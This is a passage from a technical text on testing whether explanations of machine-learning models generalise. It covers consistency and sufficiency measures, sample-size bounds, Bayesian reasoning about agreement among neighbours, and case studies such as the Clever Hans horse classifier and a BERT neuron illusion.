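| Sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Test records for which the method returns this rule | 2,364 | 53 |
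| Of these, records with the same prediction | 2,364 | 53 |
| Consistency | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The test set is about a third of the 48,842 records, so the short rule covers roughly 45% of it and the long rule about 10%. The long rule cuts the share of exceptions from 5.2% to 2.1%. Every record that meets the long rule also meets the short one, and the extra conditions exclude 5,748 records, of which 5,394 (94%) have the same prediction as the original. The long rule therefore avoids 354 exceptions but leaves out more than fifteen times as many correct cases. Someone deciding one person's case may still prefer it, but the short rule is better for describing how the model treats people without a college education.

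The threshold is only a minimum, so the short rule could reach 0.95 when the search required 0.5. About three-quarters of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so an empty rule would also score about 0.75 if the model's predictions were split the same way. Education therefore adds about 0.2 to the empty rule's score.

### Explanations without a stated scope

Calculating sufficiency requires a way to tell whether an explanation applies to a new instance. This is easy for an anchor, because its conditions describe a region of the input space, and just as easy for a path through a decision tree. Each instance follows exactly one path through a tree, so consistency and sufficiency are equal for trees.

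Feature attributions often come without a stated region where they apply, so when one fails on a new instance, that instance may lie outside its scope. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore assess feature attributions by consistency alone.

LIME can fail even on consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues applied it to a model that gives one label if two features have the same sign and another if the signs differ. The instances (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) differ only in the first feature and get different labels. For both, LIME gave the first feature no importance and the second a score of 0.44 in favour of the predicted label, so the explanations were identical even though the labels differed.

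SHAP has perfect consistency because its scores for an instance add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two instances with the same scores must have the same output. But this guarantee depends only on the total, so it would hold even if the scores credited features that the model ignores. The model's gradient, used as an explanation, lacks this guarantee because it shows how the output changes but not its level.

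A nearest-neighbour explanation justifies a prediction by pointing to a similar stored example, called a prototype. Its consistency is the probability that instances with the same prototype get the same label. For sufficiency, Dasgupta and colleagues offer two ways to decide whether a prototype applies to an instance. Under the first, it applies if it is the closest prototype, which can be checked only with the full set of prototypes. Under the second, it applies to every instance within a fixed distance, so it works like an anchor and anyone who knows the distance measure can check it. A counterfactual explanation names the closest instance with a different label. Its scope can also be checked, because it implies that every closer instance gets the original label.

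Even a stated region is of little use if hardly any data fall inside it. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* considers an auditor who sees only a sample of instances with their predictions and explanations. Each explanation consists of a region and a simple classifier that should match the model there. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of instances the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the data in the smallest region.

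With many features, $\lambda$ can be tiny. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, where the middle sphere has a different label from the other two. If a linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere has a ball as its region, either it disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data. With 20 features, that is less than one instance in a billion. A researcher who can query the model freely is better off than the auditor, but the extra queries would mostly be about invented instances.

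### Why an explanation has to recur

Dasgupta and colleagues estimate global consistency and sufficiency from $n$ sampled instances. For each instance $x_i$, let $N_i$ be the number of sampled instances to which its explanation applies, including $x_i$ itself, and let $S_i$ be the number of those with the same label as $x_i$. The estimate is

$$\widehat{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[N_i > 1]\,\frac{S_i - 1}{N_i - 1}.$$

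Subtracting one excludes $x_i$ from its own test. If the explanation applies to no other sampled instance, it can't be tested, and $x_i$ contributes zero. When measuring consistency, $N_i$ counts only the instances that received the same explanation as $x_i$.

The estimate therefore tends to be too low. If $m$ is the true value, the expected squared error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\widehat{M} - m)^2\bigr] \le \frac{4}{n} + \Bigl(\sum_{\pi} p(\pi)\,e^{-(n-1)q(\pi)}\Bigr)^2,$$

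where $p(\pi)$ is the share of instances that receive explanation $\pi$ and $q(\pi)$ is the share counted when testing it. The term $4/n$ covers chance variation, and the squared sum covers explanations that turn up only once in the sample.

The bound depends on how often each explanation recurs. Suppose that $n = 1{,}000$, that all explanations are equally common and that each applies only to the instances that receive it. With 100 different explanations, the squared sum is negligible and the bound is 0.004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.06. With 1,000 explanations, the bound is 0.14 and the typical error could be as large as 0.37.

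The general formula that Dasgupta and colleagues give for sample size can require far more records than the estimator needs in practice. They tested the estimator on decision trees that served as both model and explanation, so the true value was 1. With 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 0.9 after 4,300 records. The formula would require about 14 million records to guarantee a typical error of 0.1.

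They also explained a linear model of film reviews in several ways. Highlighting the word with the largest weight gave a consistency of 0.69, and highlighting the first word of the review gave 0.37. Highlighting every word gave 0 because no two reviews were identical, but its true consistency is 1, since exact copies of a review always get the same label.

Their Claim 2 shows that no estimator can solve this problem. Take infinitely many instances, half with each label. One explainer gives every instance its own unique explanation, so its consistency and sufficiency are both 1. Another sorts the instances into pairs with opposite labels and gives both members of a pair the same explanation, so it scores 0.5 on both measures. A finite random sample has zero probability of containing both members of any pair. Every explanation in the sample is therefore unique under either explainer, and the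 data cannot show which one produced them.

Heatmaps and lists of exact scores are nearly always unique, which makes their consistency hard to estimate. Across six datasets, the estimated consistency of exact SHAP scores was between 0 and 0.03, although the true value is known to be 1. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest rounding the scores, keeping only their signs, or treating explanations within a set distance of each other as the same. Rounding to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95 on the Adult dataset but left it at 0 on a chess dataset, where keeping only the signs gave 0.33.

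Coarser explanations are easier to test but contain less information. If 90% of instances get the same label, an explainer that returns the same sentence every time has a consistency of $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. On a bank-marketing dataset, rounding LIME's scores to one decimal place left very few distinct explanations, yet estimated consistency was 0.87. Researchers need to compare such a score with a constant explanation's score on the same data.

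### Dependence on the population

Both measures depend on $\mu$, so the same explainer can be reliable for one population and unreliable for another. In an example from Dasgupta and colleagues, a simple explanation of an animal classifier might safely leave out marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

They tested this by dividing Adult test records into two populations, one in which about 90% of people earned $50,000 or less and one that was almost balanced. Of the four explainers they compared, anchors had the highest consistency in the first population (0.93), and rounded SHAP scores had the highest in the balanced one (0.89). The 0.89 is more impressive because, if predictions were split in the same way as incomes, a constant explanation would score about 0.5 in the balanced population and about 0.82 in the first.

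Anyone who reports either measure needs to state which population it covers, such as the nearest neighbours or the whole class.

### Bounds for locally fitted explanations

LIME can create as many altered copies of an instance as it needs. But methods such as MAPLE fit a simple model around each instance using a fixed set of real data, giving nearby instances the most weight. If only a few instances are nearby, the simple model can fit them by chance and fail on the next one. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) derive a limit on this failure in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*.

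Their measure of error is mirrored neighbourhood fidelity. Take a real instance $x$ from the data distribution $D$, choose a point $x'$ from a neighbourhood $N_x$ around it, and apply to $x$ the simple model $g_{x'}$ fitted at $x'$:

$$\mathrm{MNF} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\bigl[(f(x) - g_{x'}(x))^2\bigr].$$

This measure of transfer is the average squared error when an explanation from a nearby point is applied unchanged to a real instance, so lower values are better despite the name. The usual version does the reverse, applying the explanation of a real instance to points around it, many of which may be unrealistic.

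Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error on new instances is at most the error on the $m$ instances used for fitting plus a term of order

$$\rho \cdot \mathcal{R} \cdot \ln m.$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ measures how easily the family of simple models can fit random noise, and it typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. The factor $\rho$ increases as the neighbourhoods overlap less, from 1 if they all coincide to $\sqrt{m}$ if none overlap.

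In a simple case they work out, $\rho$ depends only on the share of the data in each neighbourhood. With 10,000 instances, and without constants or the logarithm, the extra term changes as follows.

| Instances in each neighbourhood | $\rho$ | Size of $\rho/\sqrt{m}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |

The extra term shrinks with the square root of the number of instances in each neighbourhood, much as the error of an average shrinks with the size of the sample. But a simple model has more difficulty fitting the instances in a wide neighbourhood. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, explain that a linear explanation can approximate a more complex function only in smaller neighbourhoods.

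In experiments with neural networks on several regression datasets, Li and colleagues found neighbourhood widths at which $\rho$ grew only as about $m^{0.2}$ while the explanations still fitted well. On most datasets, widening the neighbourhood reduced the gap between errors on old and new instances. Over some ranges of width, it also lowered the error on new instances, even as the fit to the old ones got worse. Shrinking the neighbourhood until the explanation fits perfectly may therefore make it less likely to transfer.

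The theorem requires the model and the neighbourhoods to be fixed in advance, using separate data. It bounds only the average error over all instances, so the explanation of any one instance may still transfer badly. It also concerns mirrored fidelity, which existing methods such as MAPLE do not directly minimise. For images and other data with many features, practical neighbourhoods hardly overlap, and the bound becomes too large to be useful.

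### Guarantees for explanations of single neurons

A neuron in a network produces a number for every input, and its explanation is usually a concept, such as "cat", that is present when the number is high. Researchers find the concept by comparing the neuron's response with candidate concepts on a set of images called the probing dataset. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives conditions under which the match will hold on new images.

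They treat neuron identification as machine learning in reverse, because the goal is to find a human label that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches a human label. Theorems about how well training generalises therefore also apply to neuron identification.

Suppose that the measure of similarity is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron is active if and only if the concept is present. With $n$ images and $|C|$ candidate concepts, the measured accuracy of every candidate lies within

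$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is 0.023. The concept with the highest measured accuracy is then at most $2r$, or 0.046, less accurate than the best candidate. The formula includes the number of candidates because a long list gives a poor concept more chances to match the neuron by luck.

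Other measures, such as AUROC, need more data when the concept is rare. AUROC is the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a random image with the concept than to one without it. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept, the margin for AUROC is about 32 times as wide as the margin for accuracy. In the same example it is 0.73, which is too wide for the guarantee to be useful.

In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy settled fastest, but the value it settles on can be misleading. One simulated neuron is active on 5% of images, while its concept appears in 0.1%. Accuracy is 95%, largely because most images neither activate the neuron nor show the concept. Fewer than 2% of the images that activate the neuron show the concept.

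These guarantees require a finite list of candidate explanations and a probing dataset sampled at random from the population of interest. They hold even if every candidate is poor, but then they ensure only that the researcher has found one close to the best on the list.

Yan and colleagues also test whether the answer depends on the particular images in the probing dataset. They resample it many times with replacement, identify a concept each time and collect the most frequent answers into a set. They derive a lower limit on the probability that this set contains the right concept. The limit requires the right concept to be among the candidates and to beat every other by a margin $\Delta$. For accuracy, with the same 1,000 concepts and 10,000 images, the theory limits the chance of a wrong answer in one run to 0.7% if $\Delta$ is 0.05, but gives no useful limit if $\Delta$ is 0.02. The calculation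 also treats the runs as independent, although every resample comes from the same probing dataset and would share its faults.

### The same prediction for a different reason

A high score on any of these measures shows that the explanation matches the model's outputs over some set of instances, but not that the model produced those outputs for the reason given.

Consistency does not depend on the wording of the explanation. If a programmer changed the explainer to print "contains a sofa" wherever it prints "contains a zebra", its consistency would stay the same. Measuring sufficiency would reveal the change, because savannah photographs do not contain sofas, but it cannot distinguish an explanation that mentions zebras from one that mentions dry grass if the two always appear together. The bounds of Li and colleagues have a similar limitation. If two features always have equal values, a linear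 explanation fits equally well with all its weight on either one.

Testing an anchor on altered instances removes some of this ambiguity, but the anchor may still contain conditions that have no effect. The long rule for the Adult record includes a limit on the survey weight, roughly the number of people the record represents. It is unclear from the counts whether this condition contributed to the higher sufficiency or whether excluding people with capital gains was enough. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accordingly treat a match with the model's predictions as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation.

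Yan and colleagues describe a case in which a chest X-ray model predicts pneumonia using a neuron that supposedly detects lung opacity but in fact responds to hospital-specific markings. If the opacity and the markings nearly always occur together in the probing dataset, the explanation "lung opacity" will score well there and on any new X-rays from the same source.

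## How much agreement among neighbours should raise confidence

Philosophers of science use the term "confirmation" for the support that evidence gives a hypothesis. Agreement among neighbours can give an explanation this kind of support, and Bayes' theorem gives a rule for how much it should raise confidence. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's earlier probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1.

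### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and an explanation method attributes the label to dry grass. The class is every photograph the classifier labels "savannah", and the original photograph belongs to a cluster of similar pictures of zebras on open plains. A researcher considers three hypotheses, with probabilities invented for this example.

- Class-wide (0.3): the label depends on dry grass across the class.
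- Cluster (0.4): it depends on dry grass only in the zebra cluster.
- Artefact (0.3): the method produced the explanation by mistake, and it is true of none of the photographs.

The researcher tests the explanation on other photographs. If the explanation is true, a photograph agrees with probability 0.9, because even a good test sometimes gives the wrong result. If it is false, a photograph agrees by chance with probability 0.3.

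If five near neighbours from the cluster all agree, the class-wide hypothesis gets $0.3 \times 0.9^5 = 0.177$, the cluster hypothesis $0.4 \times 0.9^5 = 0.236$ and the artefact hypothesis $0.3 \times 0.3^5 = 0.0007$. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the new probabilities. The last column of the table gives the result if the five photographs come from across the class but outside the cluster.

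| Hypothesis | Before testing | After five agreements in the cluster | After five agreements outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wide | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Cluster | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.005 |
| Artefact | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Agreement among near neighbours practically rules out the artefact, but it can't distinguish the class-wide hypothesis from the cluster hypothesis, because both make that agreement equally likely. The odds between them stay at three to four however many near neighbours agree, so the probability of the class-wide hypothesis can never rise above 3/7, or 0.43. A single agreement outside the cluster would raise that probability from 0.30 to 0.56.

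That ceiling comes from the starting probabilities. A researcher who began with 0.6 for the class and 0.1 for the cluster would reach 0.86 for the class after the same five agreements, without learning anything about which of the two is right.

The five agreements are much better evidence about the next near neighbour, which will agree with probability 0.90. Bertrand Russell made the general point in a passage that Thagard (2009) quotes in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*. If we know that certain men have died, it is more probable that Socrates is mortal than that all men are, because the general claim implies the one about Socrates but not the reverse. Russell therefore advised arguing directly from the known cases to the new one. Thagard agrees that this avoids overgeneralising, but he points out that a general rule may explain why something happens.

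### When the method repeats its mistakes

The example assumes that an artefact seldom recurs, which is false for a method that tends to highlight large textured areas. Such a method will pick out the grass in nearly every similar photograph, whatever the classifier uses. If the test only reruns the method, an artefact might produce agreement with probability 0.9, the same as a true explanation. Five agreements from near neighbours would then leave the three probabilities unchanged at 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. Choosing neighbours because their explanations match has a similar effect, since it makes agreement likely under every hypothesis.

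Testing more distant photographs helps only if the mistake does not recur there. If the method highlights grass with probability 0.9 throughout the class, regardless of what the classifier uses, five agreements outside the cluster also should not change the researcher's confidence, because they are equally likely under all three hypotheses. The researcher needs a different test, such as painting over the grass and checking whether the label changes. This test can mislead if painting over any large area changes the label, so the researcher should also paint over an equally large patch of sky.

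### How many agreements are enough

A researcher who prefers not to assign starting probabilities can estimate the agreement rate directly. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, all $k$ trials agree with probability $p^k$. The 95% lower bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 0.05:

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/k}.$$

| Agreements in as many trials | 95% lower bound on the agreement rate |
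|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

Five agreements out of five are therefore compatible with an explanation that fails on almost half of the population. In ten trials, a single failure reduces the lower bound from 0.74 to 0.61. It also raises the number of trials needed to reach a lower bound of 0.95 from 59 to 93.

Near neighbours are rarely independent trials of a claim about the class, because whatever makes the explanation hold for one tends to make it hold for the others. If every pair of results has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is $1 + (n-1)\rho$ times as large as it would be for independent results. The $n$ neighbours then carry as much information about the average as

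$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty neighbours count as about 6.9 if $\rho = 0.1$, and as about 1.9 if $\rho = 0.5$. Adding more neighbours soon stops helping, since $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$. At $\rho = 0.5$, a thousand neighbours count as fewer than two independent trials.

Replacing 20 with 1.9 in the formula for the lower bound reduces the bound from 0.86 to about 0.21. The second figure is only a rough guide, because the exact bound depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose in half of all neighbourhoods every neighbour gives the same result, while in the rest the results are independent. The correlation is again 0.5, but the bound for twenty agreements is 0.10.

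The right value of $\rho$ depends on the claim. Twenty photographs drawn at random from the zebra cluster are independent evidence about that cluster but correlated evidence about the class, because anything peculiar to the cluster affects all twenty. The twenty nearest neighbours are not a random sample of either the cluster or the class.

One neighbourhood is not enough to estimate $\rho$, because twenty agreements look the same whether or not they are independent. The researcher has to test several neighbourhoods and compare the variation between them with the variation inside them. For a claim about the class, spreading the same number of tests over more clusters also gives more evidence. At $\rho = 0.5$, 100 tests give as much evidence as about 18 independent ones if they cover ten photographs in each of ten clusters, and as much as about 67 if they cover two in each of 50.

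### Why one case is sometimes enough

Scientists sometimes generalise from very few cases, and with good reason. *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) quotes John Stuart Mill, who asked why a single instance can sometimes establish a general claim, while in other cases a huge number of instances without a known exception hardly support one.

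Psychologists, citing *Variability and confirmation* (Thagard and Nisbett, 1982), say that the answer depends on how much a kind of thing varies in the property concerned. It takes fewer instances to generalise about how a metal burns than about the colour of a kind of bird, because birds vary more in colour than metals do in how they burn. In an example from Nisbett and colleagues, people expect either every sample of a chemical element to conduct electricity or none. *Discovering the Wave Theory of Sound* (Thagard and Holyoak, 1985) also includes an example based on the 1982 paper.

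Let $u$ be the probability, before any test, that a class is uniform, meaning that an explanation holds for all of its members or for none. These two cases are equally likely. If the class is not uniform, the share of members for which the explanation holds is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The table gives the probability that the explanation holds for every member after a run of agreements, assuming random sampling and a test that is always correct.

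| Probability that the class is uniform | After 1 agreement | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

One agreement from a class that is almost certainly uniform supports the general claim far better than twenty from a class that probably isn't. But most of the support in the top row was there before the test. If the class is uniform, the explanation holds for all members or for none, and the agreement only settles which. The belief that the class is uniform needs separate evidence.

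Stuart Russell (1986), in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*, looks for such evidence in what he calls higher-level regularities, patterns in the world that add indirect support for a generalisation to the support from its own instances. If a researcher has already found that the classifier's labels "forest", "desert" and "tundra" depend on ground cover throughout each class, one photograph may be enough to extend the same explanation to "savannah". If the explanation varied from cluster to cluster in those classes, even twenty similar photographs would be weak evidence for extending it.

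How uniform a class is also depends on which property is compared. Photographs labelled "savannah" may differ greatly in which animal influences the label but hardly at all in whether the ground influences it. A researcher who finds the class uniform for one kind of explanation therefore can't assume it is uniform for another.

Interpretability researchers have no experience with neural networks comparable to chemists' centuries of experience with how elements vary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that research into the internal mechanisms of language models lacks a coherent theory of which findings generalise from one model to another. Without such a theory, a researcher who finds that explanations are uniform across classes in one model has little basis for assuming the same of the next.

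Thagard and Nisbett's argument also explains why additional near neighbours add so little evidence. A tight neighbourhood is likely to be uniform, so one or two agreements may be enough to extend the explanation across it, and the remaining neighbours mostly repeat them.

### Whether varied evidence confirms more

In the worked example, five agreements from across the class supported the class-wide hypothesis much more than five from the cluster did. This fits the variety-of-evidence thesis that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than uniform evidence does, other things being equal.

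Bayesian philosophers have defended the thesis in two ways. One defence is that varied evidence eliminates more of the rival hypotheses, as the photographs from outside the cluster eliminate the cluster hypothesis. The other is that evidence confirms less if earlier evidence already made it likely. Bayes' theorem can be written as

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E)},$$

where $H$ is the hypothesis and $E$ the new evidence. After five near agreements, a sixth has a probability of 0.90 whichever of the surviving hypotheses is true, so observing it leaves the class-wide hypothesis at 0.43. Agreement from a photograph outside the cluster has a probability of only 0.56, and observing it raises the class-wide hypothesis to 0.69.

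Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found counterexamples, which arise when the researcher doubts the source of the evidence. Their model treats an unreliable source as one that gives random answers, as Claveau (2013) explains in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*. Suppose an explanation method is reliable with probability $r = 0.2$, in which case it always gives the right answer. If it is unreliable, it answers "yes" with probability $a = 0.2$, whatever the truth. The hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5, and the researcher gets two "yes" answers, either from one method used twice or from two separate methods.

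With separate methods, the two answers multiply the odds on the hypothesis by

$$\left(\frac{r + (1-r)a}{(1-r)a}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.36}{0.16}\right)^2 \approx 5.1.$$

With one method used twice, the factor is

$$\frac{r + (1-r)a^2}{(1-r)a^2} = \frac{0.232}{0.032} \approx 7.3.$$

Two positive results raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.88 if they come from one method and to 0.84 if they come from two, so here the less varied evidence supports the hypothesis more strongly. An unreliable method would give two positive results in a row only 4% of the time, so the repeated result is good evidence that the method is reliable. With two methods, the researcher has only one result by which to judge each.

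In the model, using one method twice is better only if $2(1-r)(1-a) > 1$. This requires $r < 0.5$, meaning that the method is more likely to be unreliable than reliable.

Claveau shows that the thesis holds again if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random. Suppose that an unreliable method has a 0.2 probability of being one that always answers "yes", and otherwise always answers "no". Using the same method a second time adds nothing, so two "yes" answers multiply the odds of the hypothesis by only 0.36/0.16, or about 2.3. Its probability rises to 0.69, compared with 0.84 for two separate methods.

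But Claveau also found that, when independence is a matter of degree, more of it does not always strengthen confirmation. For example, two methods might rely on the same software, so that both are reliable or neither is, but each has its own bias when the software is faulty. Two answers of "yes" then multiply the odds by 7.3, more than they would if the methods were fully independent. This is because the two biases would seldom both favour "yes", so the matching answers are evidence that the software works.

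Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, likewise find that the value of consistent results depends on how one models unreliability. For explanation methods, systematic bias is usually a more realistic assumption than random error. The unwanted Shapley scores that similar neighbours share are an example. LIME also makes random errors, but a researcher can detect these by rerunning it on the same instance. Bovens and Hartmann's counterexamples therefore give little support for treating one method's agreement across twenty similar inputs as strong evidence.

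### Why failures and successes have different weight

One failure on a near neighbour usually lowers the probability of a broad claim by more than one success raises it. The table shows how a single test would change the starting probabilities in the worked example.

| Result of one test | Class-wide | Cluster | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Near neighbour agrees | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
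| Near neighbour fails | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Photograph outside the cluster agrees | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Photograph outside the cluster fails | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The explanation is most likely to hold for a near neighbour. Both the class-wide and the cluster hypotheses predict success there, so a success adds little support for either, while a failure is evidence against both. The researcher gives success a probability of 0.72 before the test, so a success would change their beliefs less than a failure would.

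The difference is greatest for a claim that allows no exceptions, because a single genuine failure refutes it and no number of successes can prove it. The difference is much smaller for a claim that allows some exceptions. In the example, a true explanation would fail at least once in six tests 47% of the time. If five near neighbours agree and a sixth fails, the probability of the class-wide hypothesis barely changes, from 0.428 to 0.423, and that of the artefact hypothesis rises only to 0.01.

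Earlier results affect whether a failure shows that the explanation is wrong or only that it is too broad. If the first photograph tested lies outside the cluster and fails, the probability of the cluster hypothesis rises to 0.54, but that of the artefact hypothesis also rises, to 0.40. The researcher can't tell whether to narrow the explanation or abandon it. If five near neighbours have already agreed, the probabilities after the same failure are 0.90 for the cluster hypothesis and 0.003 for the artefact hypothesis. The near neighbours could not establish that the explanation holds for the whole class, but they make it reasonable to treat the failure as a limit on its scope.

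Some apparent failures are cases the explanation never covered. A photograph of bare rock labelled "savannah" has no grass to paint over, so it counts against the claim that grass explains every "savannah" label, but not against the narrower claim that the label depends on grass wherever grass is present.

A researcher can also narrow an explanation too quickly. If the dry-grass explanation fails on a photograph taken at dusk, "dry grass in daylight" fits all the results so far, but so would any other description that excludes that photograph. To test the narrower claim, the researcher needs new photographs taken in daylight and at dusk. If painting over the grass changes the label in nine out of ten new daylight pictures but only three out of ten at dusk, the restriction has some support. If the results are about the same in both, time of day was not the reason for the failure.

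Another way to narrow a claim is to reduce the radius of the neighbourhood, which makes sense if the failures lie further from the original than the successes do. But if the third-nearest neighbour fails and the other nine of the ten nearest agree, a radius small enough to exclude the failure would keep only two of the nine agreements. The researcher could instead accept an occasional exception, repeat the test in case it misfired, or look for a measure of similarity that separates the failed photograph from the rest, and then try that measure on photographs that weren't used to choose it.

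## Studies of image and text classifiers: from one example to a class

In 2019, researchers studying image classifiers took an explanation from single photographs of horses, worked out which part of the class it covered, and confirmed the explanation by editing photographs. A 2021 study of a language model shows how extending an explanation beyond the original examples can go wrong.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

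*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that applies a linear model to a statistical summary of an image's small patches. Both classifiers were accurate on horses.

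The researchers explained individual predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a feature-attribution method. LRP starts from the model's output for a class and passes it back through the model, one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its score $R_j$ among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

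If a unit with a score of 10 received contributions of 3 and 2 from two earlier units, it passes 6 back to the first and 4 to the second. A heatmap displays the scores that reach the pixels, which add up to the model's output.

The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. Some of the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where the photograph had a source tag, a short text crediting its origin. Nobody had noticed that these tags were distinctive of horse photographs.

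Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse photographs, which significantly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse". The Ferrari photograph is particularly good evidence that the tag produced the label, because it shares almost nothing else with the horse photographs. Neighbouring horse photographs would also have contained grass, riders and fences, any of which might have produced the label.

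The researchers named this kind of behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the same name for any model that relies on unintended cues in its training data, and cites cases in classification and anomaly detection.

### How much of the class the tag explained

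A few heatmaps can't show how common a pattern is, and reading thousands of them takes too long. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups.

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, a method that uses the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities.
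4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates that the groups are well separated.
5. Have a person inspect the groups.

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. The heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding in another. In the other two groups, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, they highlighted the source tag.

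About a fifth of the photographs whose true label was "horse" had a tag, so the tag can explain the classifier's decisions on at most about a fifth of them. Ten of these photographs chosen at random would include about two with a tag, while ten chosen for their similar heatmaps could all have one. A researcher who looked only at the second ten might conclude that the classifier always relies on the tag.

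SpRAy forms its groups from the explanations, as CohEx and R-LOCO do, so agreement within a group doesn't show that the heatmaps are right. The evidence that they are right comes from cutting tags out of images and adding tags to them. The grouping also depends on where the highlighted pixels lie, which is probably why one cause, the tag, produced two groups.

Averaging the heatmaps would have hidden these differences. In photographs of ships, the most important region might be the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow, but the average heatmap for the class highlights only the centre of the image.

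SpRAy also found a problem in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye.

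Deep networks have largely replaced Fisher vector classifiers since then, but the aeroplane result shows that deep networks can learn from the same kind of accidental pattern in the data.

### A neuron that seemed to stand for a concept

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where an explanation fitted a set of similar examples but failed elsewhere. BERT, a language model from 2018, converts a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron in the final layer. To find out what a neuron represents, they looked for a pattern shared by the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most strongly.

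For neuron 221, the top sentences among 164,246 questions from Quora included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The neuron seemed to detect song titles, or questions with that structure. With the same model, the top sentences in a set of 58,645 Wikipedia passages included reports of dated events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940, and those in a sample of sentences from novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

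To see how common this was, the researchers showed people sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Two people judged each set, and the sentences came from four datasets totalling 624,712 sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers), and others contained sentences picked at random.

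| Sentences in the set | Both people saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets. The patterns were clear within a dataset but often changed between datasets. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron has a special role in the model.

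Part of the reason is that the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, so the sentences with the highest activation in each dataset also come from different regions. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from the 768 numbers with high accuracy.

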